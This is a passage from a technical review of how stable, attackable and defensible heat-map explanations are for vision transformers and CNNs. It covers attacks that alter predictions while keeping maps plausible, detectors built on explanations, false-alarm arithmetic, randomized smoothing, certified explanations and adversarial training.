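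X-Shift also transferred to other CLIP encoders, though with less effect. Perturbations left overlaps of 0.44 to 0.58 on the encoder they were built for. Those built on ViT-B/32 left an overlap of 0.63 on ViT-L/14, and those built on ViT-L/14 left an overlap of 0.86 on ViT-B/32. Example images also show changes in RISE and two other kinds of heat map, but Babadi and Karimipour describe those maps as diffuse on CLIP even before an attack.

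### Are saliency maps less stable on a ViT?

For the simplest explainer, the noise benchmark contradicts the theory paper's experiments, though the two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect. In the benchmark, saliency maps were much less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, with scores of 2.69 and 0.77. When Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the worst perturbation, gradient maps were more sensitive on the ResNet-50 than on the ViT, with sensitivities of 0.61 and 0.11.

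| | Noise benchmark | Worst-case test |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Largest effect of three random draws | Search for the largest rotation of the map |
| Size of perturbation | Not stated | Very small (total length 1) |
| Score | Change in maps scaled to the range 0 to 1 | Angle between the two maps |
| Output explained | Class logit | Log-probability of the class |
| Training | Public pretrained weights | From scratch on Imagenette |
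| Test images | 1,000 from ImageNet | 500 from Imagenette |

In the eXIAA experiments, Pesce and colleagues applied both random noise and a deliberate attack to the same two models. At the setting in the table above, noise changed saliency maps less on the ViT than on ResNet-18, and the attack changed them more. These results are evidence against the obvious explanation, that ViTs are fragile under noise but hard to attack.

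Perturbation size could better explain why the benchmark and the worst-case test disagree. In the eXIAA experiments, the weakest noise changed saliency maps by 22% on ResNet-18 and 9% on ViT-B/16, while the strongest changed them by 81% and 91%. The ranking reversed even though the models and the score stayed the same. The worst-case test used tiny perturbations, so this pattern would reconcile the two results if the benchmark used fairly strong noise. But the benchmark paper does not give its noise level, and ResNet-18 may not behave like ResNet-50.

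The scoring methods themselves could also cause a disagreement. The benchmark scales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, so every pixel's scaled value depends on the highest one. If one pixel in a map is 10, another is 0, and the rest are 1, scaling changes the rest to 0.1. If noise lowers the highest value from 10 to 5, scaling changes them to 0.2 instead. The scaled map has then changed by about 100% of its length, although the unscaled map has turned by only 1.3 degrees, which is a change of 0.02 by the angle-based score.

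This effect would be largest for concentrated maps, and the ViT's saliency maps were more concentrated than the ResNet's (0.64 against 0.46 on the benchmark's scale). It is also unclear whether the maps were always scaled. Two maps of 224 by 224 values between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart, so the score of 523 for Grad-CAM++ must come from unscaled maps or from division by a small number. A few extreme images may also have inflated the saliency average, but readers can't check this because the paper gives medians only for the two Grad-CAM methods. Neither team has scored its maps with the other's measure, so the effect of the choice of measure is untested.

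Training is another untested explanation. The ViT in the worst-case test had no large-scale pretraining. Three other studies suggest that such differences matter:

- *DAVE* (2026), which introduces an explainer for ViTs, reports that noise changed the class probabilities of a ViT-B/16 more than those of DeiT-III-B/16, a model of the same size with different training.
- In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of CNNs became more sensitive to small perturbations as training progressed and accuracy rose.
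- *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes training that rewards consistent maps when an image is mirrored, which raised the stability score of a ViT-B/16 from 0.14 to 0.27.

None of the three compares saliency maps on a ViT and a CNN, so they show only that training can affect stability. The second also shows how much CNNs differ from one another. VGG16 had by far the most sensitive Grad-CAM maps and ConvNeXt the least sensitive. The order reversed with CRAFT, an explainer that uses learned visual concepts.

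The dataset also matters, since the ranking of the two networks in the worst-case test reversed on STL-10. ReLU activation is probably not the cause, because the ViT's gradient maps were no less stable with GELU.

A decisive test would apply the same perturbations, from tiny to large, to the benchmark's pretrained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and score every map in both ways. Repeating the test after training both networks from scratch on the same photographs would separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

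## Experiments on detection: can an explanation reveal a manipulated image?

An attack that changes a prediction often disturbs the heat map as well, even when the attacker doesn't try to control it. If the label of a chest X-ray changes and the heat map highlights the shoulder, a radiologist or a program that checks heat maps might notice the odd map and distrust the label. Detectors built on this idea catch many ordinary attacks. But an attacker can also control the map, and few researchers have tested their detectors against an attacker who knows how the detectors work.

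### Traces of an ordinary attack

The most direct approach, described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), is to train a second classifier to distinguish explanations of clean images from those of attacked ones. Early detectors of this kind used saliency maps, or scores computed by leaving out one feature at a time.

Much of the support for using explanations to detect manipulated images comes from individual observations. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) cites work in which the region highlighted by Grad-CAM shifted consistently in all models under attack. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows such a shift on a chest X-ray. In *Protego* (2025), Wu, Pan and colleagues show that a gradient-weighted version of Rollout highlights an eagle's head and beak in the clean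 photograph but the edges of the picture after an attack. These examples do not show how often maps shift, or whether harmless noise would shift them as far.

*Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) reports that after an ordinary black-box attack on ViTs, the highlighted regions had an intersection over union of only about 0.4 with the original ones. For two regions of equal size, this means about 57% of each region's area is shared.

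*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect a trace. If Integrated Gradients takes the original image x as its baseline and the attacked image x + δ as its input, the scores add up to the change in the prediction that the attack caused:

$$p(x+\delta) - p(x) = \sum_i M_i \;\le\; \sum_i |M_i| ,$$

where p is the probability of the wrong class and M_i the score of pixel value i. A large change in the prediction therefore requires a map whose scores are at least as large in total. The guarantee is weak, however. A rise of 0.9 in the probability, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, adds only 0.000006 to each. The calculation also requires the original image, which a detector in use does not have.

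### The balance of positive and negative evidence

Most heat maps show only the regions that support a class. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced an explainer called BiCAM that also keeps the negative scores, which mark regions that count against the class. For patch p, the score is

$$m_p = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \alpha_{\ell h p}\,\big(v_{\ell h p}\cdot w_{\ell h}\big),$$

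where α is the attention weight from the class token to the patch in head h of layer ℓ, v is the patch's value vector, and w is the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's attention output. The sum covers the last eight of a ViT-B/16's twelve layers. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses this.

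Su and Luo expected attacks to upset the balance between the two kinds of evidence, which they measure with the positive-to-negative ratio:

$$\text{PNR} = \frac{\sum_p \max(m_p, 0)}{\sum_p \max(-m_p, 0) + \epsilon} .$$

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation budget. If the positive scores add up to 6 and the negative ones to 4, the ratio is 1.5. If an attack changes the sums to 6.5 and 3.1, the ratio rises to 2.1. The detection score is this rise, 0.6 in the example.

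The experiments tested the score on photographs from VOC 2012, a standard collection of everyday scenes, using only those with at least two kinds of object. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Attack | Average rise in the ratio | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| PGD | 0.57 | 0.78 |
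| C&W, which searches for a very small change that alters the label | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The average AUROC is 0.80. If the scores of clean and attacked images both followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would still misclassify about 28% of each group. The ratio therefore helps distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but not reliably.

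It is also unclear whether the test matches real use. The score is defined as an image's ratio minus the ratio for its clean original, so a detector would need the image that the attacker has replaced. Under this definition, every clean image would score exactly zero, and the average rise and spread that Su and Luo report for PGD should give an AUROC of about 0.97. The reported AUROC is 0.78, so the clean images must have had varying scores in the detection test, but the paper does not explain how. If the test compared raw ratios instead, a detector would not need the originals, and the results would be more relevant in practice.

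Su and Luo chose scenes with several objects because attacks disrupt predictions more in such scenes and because the negative scores fall on competing objects, which keeps the ratio's denominator stable. A chest X-ray may have no competing object, so the results may not carry over to medical images. Su and Luo acknowledge that they did not compare the ratio with dedicated detectors or test it against an attacker who knows about it.

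### Detection without the original image

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) does not need the original image, because it builds a substitute. It hides a random half of the input's patches, and a separate network, trained only on clean images, fills them in from the rest. This removes part of any perturbation. The ViT then processes both the input and the reconstruction, and the system flags the input if the distance between their attention maps is large. A second detector compares their class tokens in the same way.

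The attention detector had an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 across nine attacks on a ViT with 16-pixel patches, tested on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel images. It was especially good at detecting patch attacks that manipulate attention. The class-token detector worked better on CaiT, a variant in which the class token enters only in the later layers. Its AUROC there stayed between 0.90 and 1.00 on four attacks, while the attention detector's fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

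Wu and colleagues likewise used heat maps only to illustrate the effects of attacks. Their detector, a single linear layer that classifies the ViT's internal features, achieved an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00 on three ViTs and six attacks. Such results support detecting attacks from a model's internal signals, but they don't show that a person could recognize an attack from the heat map.

### Attacks that control the heat map

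Babadi and Karimipour shifted CLIP's heat maps without changing its labels, so a strange map does not prove that the label is wrong. A wrong label with a normal-looking map is a more serious problem for detection. AdViT, the joint attack of Abdukhamidov and colleagues, produced this result on nine transformers, including ViT, DeiT and Swin models. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the target model had classified correctly with more than 70% confidence, and a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

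When the attacker had full access to the model and the explainer, the attack changed the prediction on every image, but the new heat maps still had an intersection over union above 0.8 with the originals on all nine models. At 0.8, two regions of equal size share about 89% of their area. In a second test, the attacker could only query the target model but had full access to a different transformer as a substitute. The attack then succeeded on 82% to 100% of images, depending on the models and the explainer, and the overlap was still about 0.8, twice as high as after the ordinary black-box attack.

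Changing the predicted label while keeping the heat map similar should be harder with the class-specific method of *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* than with IA-RED². IA-RED² uses small learned modules to score patches so that the network can skip uninformative ones. Its scores do not depend on the class being explained, so a changed label does not by itself require a different map. The high overlap on the class-specific explainer is therefore the stronger evidence against using heat maps as a warning.

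Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, report a different outcome for their attack, A-SAGE. The heat maps change almost completely, but the new ones can look like sensible reasons for the wrong label. In one example, a ViT mislabels a cup of espresso as eggnog and the map highlights the pale froth. Zheng and colleagues allowed a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of the AdViT tests. They built the perturbations with full access to a substitute model, CaiT-S, and no access to the target models. These perturbations changed the predictions of a ViT-B on 79.4% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and of a ResNet-50 on 49.7%. Transfer depended heavily on the substitute. Perturbations built on a ViT-B fooled the ResNet-50 on only 21.6% of images.

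The success rates measure how often the attack changed the label, not how often it produced a convincing heat map. The only evidence that the false maps are coherent, and that they also appear on unseen models, is a set of example pictures that no independent readers judged. Whether people notice bad explanations is a separate question. Zheng and colleagues did measure the similarity between the AttnLRP maps before and after the attack on the models they had full access to, and it was close to zero. A detector that has the original map could easily notice such a change, but a radiologist who sees only the new map has nothing to compare it with.

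### Comparing several explainers

An attacker who controls the heat map from one explainer may not control the heat maps from others. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* tested this on a ResNet with four explainers. For the explainer that the attacker targeted, the average difference between the original and attacked maps was 0.01 to 0.09. For the other three, it was 0.09 to 0.74, often as large as after an ordinary PGD attack. The paper therefore suggested running several explainers together, but warned that an attacker could adapt to all of them.

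Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack. They produced 2,000 clean and 2,000 manipulated samples, computed heat maps with both explainers, and trained a classifier on the pairs of maps. The classifier had a "detection success rate" of 75%. Adding the product of the two maps as a third input raised the rate to 80%, although the product contains no information that the two maps lack.

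They call these results promising but give no false-alarm rate. If the 80% is the share of manipulated images that the detector caught, we can't interpret it without that rate, because a detector that flags every image would score 100%. If it is the share of all 4,000 samples that the detector judged correctly, guessing would score 50%.

The attack in this test also targeted only one explainer at a time, so the other explainer's map could still reveal the manipulation. Abdukhamidov and colleagues showed that each explainer is vulnerable on its own, but they did not test whether an attacker who knew about the detector could fool both explainers with one perturbation and evade detection.

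*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) describes an older detector for CNNs that combines the image with maps from four explainers. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the attacks it was trained on, when the attackers knew the classifier but not the detector. Much of this performance did not require explanations, since a component that used only the image scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on PGD and the fast gradient sign method. The explanations helped more with subtler attacks, such as untargeted C&W, where the AUROC was 0.98 for the full detector and 0.86 for the image alone. The full detector scored only 0.83 on a one-pixel attack it was not trained on.

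### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors that look reliable against attackers unaware of them often fail against informed ones, which is why *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition, is an earlier example. It used an explanation method to identify important neurons, strengthened them in a copy of the network, and rejected images on which the two networks disagreed. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reduced its detection rate to 0% on untargeted attacks, and even attacks that ignored the defence were enough. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) later found that AmI still worked against Carlini's attack with different settings, but was very sensitive to them.

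| Detector | What it uses | Result against an unaware attacker | Result against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Luo | Positive and negative evidence | AUROC 0.76–0.84 | No test |
| Wu and colleagues | Internal features | AUROC 0.92–1.00 | No test |
| Abdukhamidov and colleagues | Two explainers | 75–80% detection | No test |
| *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* | Four explainers and the image | AUROC 0.72–1.00 on CIFAR-10 | 26–45% of images escaped (partial test) |
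| Sun and colleagues | Attention maps and class tokens | AUROC 0.75–1.00 on ViTs | 12–44% of successful attacks escaped |

Wu and colleagues state that their detector withstands adaptive attacks, but they report no experiment that tests this. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* tests such attacks only partly, because its attacker targeted one component of the detector and relied on transfer to the others. Only about 10% of the images that evaded the detector also fooled the classifier. But the perturbations targeted the detector's components, so this result is little evidence of how an attacker would fare when trying to evade the detector and fool the classifier at once.

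Sun and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of their system. Without a detector, this attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of images from CIFAR-100 and 42.4% from Tiny-ImageNet. With both detectors running, the figures fell to 24.3% and 11.6% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and to 6.7% and 5.6% at a rate of 5%.

This is the most encouraging result against an informed attacker, but it may overstate the protection. The attack succeeded only about half the time even without a detector, while white-box attacks normally defeat an undefended ViT on almost every image, so a stronger attack is probably possible. Hiding patches at random also makes the attacker's search harder but doesn't rule out success. For comparison, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a CNN detector that checks for inconsistencies between layers and uses no explanations. Against a fully informed attacker with a budget of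 8/255, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The experiments usually contain about as many attacked images as clean ones, but in a hospital or a factory almost every image would be clean. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is manipulated, and that a detector misses 20% of manipulated images and flags 20% of clean ones. Among 100,000 images, it catches 80 of the 100 manipulated ones and raises false alarms on 19,980 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 80 of its 20,060 alarms, or about 0.4%, are real. A radiologist who reads 1,000 images would have to check about 200 alarms to find at most one attack.

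In general, if r is the share of manipulated images, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f} .$$

| Manipulated images | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 44% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 20% | 31% |

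When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching the last few attacks. Even perfect detection would raise the share in the first row only to 0.5%. But a stricter threshold lets more attacks through. In Sun and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, the detectors caught 88% of successful informed attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 56% at a 1% rate. If 1 in 1,000 images were such an attack, about 5% of the alarms at the stricter setting would be real.

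## Tests of defences for explanations

Developers can try to make heat maps harder to change instead of detecting manipulated images. They can process each image before the model sees it or train the model differently. Some methods based on random noise offer a mathematical guarantee, but only against perturbations far smaller than those in most attack experiments.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's single answer with a vote:

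1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Return the label that wins the most votes.
4. Use the vote shares to calculate a radius R within which no change to the image can alter the winner.

The radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and "pneumonia" wins at least 90% of the votes for a chest X-ray. The runner-up then has at most 10%, and R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

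The guarantee works because changing the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the change is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote shares can change only slightly. This holds for any model and any attack. But the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, such as 99.9%.

R limits the total length of the perturbation. A radius of 0.32 lets an attacker change one colour value by 82 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 150,528 values by about 0.2 of a step each. A budget of 8/255 per value allows a total length of up to 12.2, about 38 times the 0.32 radius. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote shares, but it makes the copies harder to recognize.

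Developers can therefore remove the noise before the copies reach the model. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser becomes part of the model. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are often used as the denoiser. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the denoising to each image and improved both guaranteed and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, but its guarantee covers only predictions, not heat maps.

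### A stable map can still be wrong

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* applies the vote to heat maps. The method computes a map for each noisy copy and marks the top K% of pixels as important. If a pixel gets the same mark in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies, its mark in the combined map cannot change within

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Pixels that fail this test get no guarantee. The default settings use 100 copies, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give a radius of 0.10. Within that radius, an attacker who changes every value equally can change each one by at most about a fifteenth of a brightness step. The guarantee applies only to the combined map, so the ordinary map for the same image can still change.

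The experiments covered 12 explainers and five ImageNet models, with 100 images. On a ResNet-18, RISE had the most guaranteed pixels when the explainers scored the input pixels directly, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. The other gradient-based methods had almost none. RISE also gave the best balance of stability and localization on ViT-B/16, where relevance propagation was not tested.

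To test whether the stable maps pointed to the right place, the experiments combined four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and explained one class at a time. A random map would place 25% of its important pixels in the correct photograph. Two gradient methods applied to the last layer of the ResNet-18 had some of the highest shares of guaranteed pixels but located the correct photograph no better than chance. Their maps showed nearly the same grid pattern on every image.

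Removing the pixels these two methods marked as important still sharply reduced the model's confidence, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness. The paper suggests that removing pixels in a grid pattern is enough to disrupt the prediction. A map can therefore have a valid stability guarantee and a good deletion score without showing what the model relied on.

### The definition of a faithful ViT

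*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) applied smoothing to attention. Its method, denoised diffusion smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and gives the result to an unmodified ViT. The smoothed attention map is the average of the attention over many noisy copies of the image.

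They call a ViT faithful if two conditions hold for every image x and every altered image x′ within a distance R:

$$\frac{|T_k(f(x')) \cap T_k(f(x))|}{k} \ge \beta, \qquad D\big(\bar y(x),\, \bar y(x')\big) \le \gamma .$$

Here f(x) is the vector of attention weights, T_k picks the k patches with the highest weights, ȳ is the predicted distribution over classes, and D measures how different two distributions are. With k = 20 and β = 0.8, at least 16 of the 20 most-attended patches must stay in the top 20. The second condition keeps the prediction nearly the same.

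Despite the name, both conditions concern stability, and neither requires the attention map to reflect what the model relied on.

The main theorem states that smoothing makes a ViT faithful in this sense if the noise is large enough:

$$\sigma^2 \ge \max\left\{\frac{\alpha R^2}{2 d_k},\; \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\gamma}\right\},$$

$$d_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\Big(2k_0\big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S} w_i^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha} + (2k_0)^{1/\alpha}\sum_{i\notin S} w_i\Big) - \frac{\ln(2k_0)}{\alpha-1}.$$

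The smoothed attention weights are denoted by w, and k₀ is the number of patches that must drop out of the top k to violate the first condition (five in the example). The set S contains the k₀ lowest-ranked patches inside the top k and the k₀ highest-ranked patches outside it. The parameter α, which must exceed 1, selects one measure from a family called Rényi divergences.

The proof compares the distributions of noisy copies of x and x′. The divergence between them is at most αR²/2σ², and later processing, including denoising and attention, cannot increase it. Attention weights sum to one, so the averaged attention can be treated as a probability distribution, and the same limit applies. If that limit is below d_k, the smallest divergence that could push k₀ patches out of the top k, the attacker cannot push out that many.

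The radius grows with the gap in weight between the last patch inside the top k and the first patch outside it. Suppose α = 2 and a single replacement would violate the condition. If these two patches have weights of 0.30 and 0.10, the theorem gives R = 0.30σ. If the weights are 0.21 and 0.19, it gives only 0.03σ. At the paper's default noise level of 8/255, these radii are about 0.01 and 0.001. The gap can be even smaller in a ViT that spreads its attention over 196 patches.

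### Results on ViT, DeiT and Swin

Hu and colleagues tested the method with PGD attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. The total length of such a change can be more than a thousand times these example radii, so the results may show that the defence helps in practice, but they do not test the guarantee. The attacks also targeted the prediction rather than the heat map.

They compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs. The theorem concerns attention weights, but the maps came from the class-specific explainer that combines attention, gradients and relevance scores. In the table, pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that a map correctly assigns to object or background, and overlap is the intersection over union, averaged across the two regions. The table also includes results from Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving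 Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, who tried to reproduce the work.

| Model and source | Pixel accuracy, undefended | Pixel accuracy, defended | Overlap, undefended | Overlap, defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT, Hu and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| ViT, Kurek and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| DeiT, Hu and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
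| DeiT, Kurek and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Swin, Hu and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The original paper also reports deletion tests, which come closer to showing whether a map is right. Without the defence, average accuracy was 38% when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 49% when the lowest-ranked were removed first. With the defence, the figures were 15% and 63%, so the defended maps separated important from unimportant pixels much better.

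Some of the original numbers are hard to explain. The ViT's classification accuracy under attack ranges from 78% to 82% depending on the explainer, although computing a heat map afterwards cannot change a prediction. Kurek and colleagues also found that the results differ by fixed steps, which would be rare in separate measurements. DeiT scores exactly 0.01 above ViT and Swin 0.02 above it, and the defence adds exactly 0.03. This pattern, with similar steps between the other explainers, holds across three datasets in all but two of 144 values.

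### What the replication confirmed

Kurek and colleagues confirmed the two main experimental trends, that the defence improved heat maps under attack and improved the results of the deletion tests. Without an attack, the ViT's maps had a pixel accuracy of 0.80 and an overlap of 0.62 in their tests, so the defence recovered a little more than half of the accuracy and overlap lost to the attack. They did not test Swin or the other two segmentation datasets, and their deletion tests used 4,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

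The results only partly support the claim that the defence works with any explainer. With Attention Rollout, pixel accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.76 on the ViT but fell from 0.68 to 0.67 on DeiT. With raw attention, it fell from 0.66 to 0.60 on DeiT. With layer-wise relevance propagation, it barely changed on either model. The largest gains on DeiT were for the original explainer and for Attribution Rollout, a newer method whose accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.79.

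The replicators examined two theorems and could not verify either as printed. One, about when the predicted label stays the same, needs a strict inequality instead of "less than or equal to". The proof of the other, the main theorem, relies on a lemma that minimizes the divergence over attention vectors that keep the top patches, when it should use those that lose them. The algebra that follows does place the vectors at the border of a violation, so the error may be in the lemma's wording and not the formula. Kurek and colleagues replaced the bound with one from earlier work, but their revised theorem states an upper limit on the noise where their proof derives a lower one.

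Another problem is that the algorithm calculates the radius from the observed vote shares without the usual allowance for sampling error. If every copy votes for the same label, the runner-up's share is zero and the radius for the prediction becomes infinite, even with only ten copies. Hu and colleagues attacked their smoothed classifier outside the calculated radius and changed the label on 23% of images at 1.5 times the radius and on 64% at twice the radius. This suggests that the radius is not much too small for labels, but they report no such test for attention maps.

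The defence's long computing time was a major disadvantage. On half of an A100 graphics processor, a run over 4,276 images with the ViT and the original explainer took 57 minutes without the defence and 10 hours 8 minutes with it. Estimated emissions rose from 98 to 471 grams of CO₂. With other explainers, the defence also made runs take about ten times as long.

These runs used only two noisy copies of each image but added nearly 8 seconds per image. Hu and colleagues had reported 0.32 seconds per denoised copy and called the method efficient. But they also suggested repeating this up to 100,000 times, which would take almost nine hours per image even at their speed. The replicators' denoiser processed one image at a time, so better software could reduce the time.

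Kurek and colleagues built their experiments on an older public demonstration. Hu and colleagues told them it was outdated but did not provide the current code, so software differences may explain some of the gaps between the two sets of results.

### Attackers who adapt to the denoiser

The replication attacked each image before applying the defence, so the attack apparently did not account for the denoiser. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that do account for a denoiser. It placed a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2 and used a perturbation budget of 3/255, but it measured task performance, not heat maps.

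With little noise, the smallest DINOv2 kept its clean classification accuracy (95.5%, against 94.9% without the denoiser), but the protection was weak. Accuracy was 46.3% under ordinary PGD and only 2.2% under an attack that also shifts, flips and rotates the image during its search. Neither attack included the denoiser in its search. Attacks that included it, at low noise, weakened the defence further.

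With much more noise, the defence withstood every attack tested, but clean accuracy fell to 80.6%. Performance on other tasks also fell, and the largest DINOv2's error in estimating depth rose by 57%. The denoiser can remove detail along with the noise, and in one example it removed a boat from the picture. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes how errors also accumulate when denoising takes many steps.

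Attackers who simulated the high-noise defence at every step did worse than those who ignored it. Each of their 50 steps used a single random draw of noise, which gives an unreliable search direction. Averaging over many draws might produce a stronger attack, so this result does not guarantee that the high-noise defence would withstand one.

Faithful ViTs use 45 denoising steps by default. That is much closer to the low-noise setting that failed in Belousov and colleagues' tests (step 10 of the diffusion process) than to their high-noise setting (step 396). Neither Hu and colleagues nor the replicators tested an adaptive attack that targets the heat maps of faithful ViTs, so it is unknown whether those maps would also fail against one.

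### Adversarial training and heat maps

Adversarial training aims to protect predictions, but it also changes a model's explanations. In 2022, Croce and Hein visualized the attention of each head in the last layer of a DeiT-S. Most heads produced sparse, similar maps in the ordinary model but focused on different objects or parts of objects in the adversarially trained one. XCiT-S, the transformer variant with convolutions, changed similarly, and patches that had stood out at random positions disappeared. Croce and Hein judged these changes by eye on a few images and did not measure the maps' faithfulness or attack them.

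A simple calculation helps explain why gradient maps also become sparser. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, the largest change in a linear model's score is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| ,$$

where g is the gradient. Compare two models with gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0). Both gradients have length 5, but the attacker can change the first model's score by 7ε and the second's by only 5ε. Training against this attack therefore favours models that rely on fewer pixels. If the limit applies to the perturbation's total length instead, the two models are equally vulnerable.

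*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for two-layer networks, in the limit of infinite data and width, using a method closely related to ordinary adversarial training. Experiments on a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 were consistent with the proof. Training against attacks limited by total length did not produce the same sparsity, so a clean-looking map may partly reflect the type of attack used in training.

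*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compared stability and faithfulness on small CNNs. Adversarial training made saliency maps steadier under random noise, while deletion-based faithfulness scores rose or stayed about the same. The score for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.42 to 0.49. Clean accuracy fell from 91% to 81% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 71% on Imagenette.

Another measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the model's output, became slightly worse on all three datasets. The paper presents this as a loss of stability, but adversarial training also makes the output change less, which raises the ratio even if the map changes no more than before. Adding a small blurring step inside the network improved the ratio and made the maps even steadier under noise. In a study of 65 graduate students, average trust rose from 2.0 out of 5 for ordinary maps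 to 3.1 with adversarial training, with or without the blur. These ratings don't measure whether the maps were correct.

Later evidence on ViTs is limited. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that, on brain scans, an adversarially trained ViT-Base spread its attention over more tokens than an ordinary one. Scans with more widely spread attention were also harder to attack, but other differences between the scans could explain this. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that training on one family of visible changes, such as blur, did not improve performance on others. No one appears to have published a test of whether adversarial training protects the heat maps of recent encoders such as DINOv3 against deliberate attack.

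### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it protects | Guarantee | Extra computation | Clean accuracy lost | Attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Label | Label fixed within R | Many runs per image | Depends on the noise | Covered within R |
| Pixel-level certification | Important pixels | Marks fixed within R = 0.10 by default | 100 heat maps per image | None if the original model still makes the prediction | Covered within R |
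| Faithful ViT | Top patches and prediction | Claimed, but the printed proof has errors | About 10 times the run time with two copies | Not measured in the replication | Tested for labels only |
| Low-noise denoising, DINOv2 | Task performance | None in these tests | Denoising each image | None in classification | Failed |
| High-noise denoising, DINOv2 | Task performance | None in these tests | Denoising each image | 14 points in classification | Held, but the attack may be weak |
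| Adversarial training | Label, and maps indirectly | None | Attacks during training | 10 to 26 points on small CNNs | Tested for labels only |
| Adversarial training with blurring | Label, and maps indirectly | None | Slightly more than without blurring | 10 to 30 points on small CNNs | Tested for labels only |

The higher learning rates and kernelized attention that Mehrpanah and colleagues studied add little computation at inference, but they require retraining and offer no guarantee for a particular image.

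Pixel-level certification has the clearest support as a way to produce heat maps that an attacker provably cannot change, and RISE is the best-tested choice of explainer on a ViT. However, the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the image. When an attacker can change each input value by up to 8/255, none of these defences has a guarantee for heat maps or a published test against an attacker who targets both the heat map and the defence.

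## Medical image experiments

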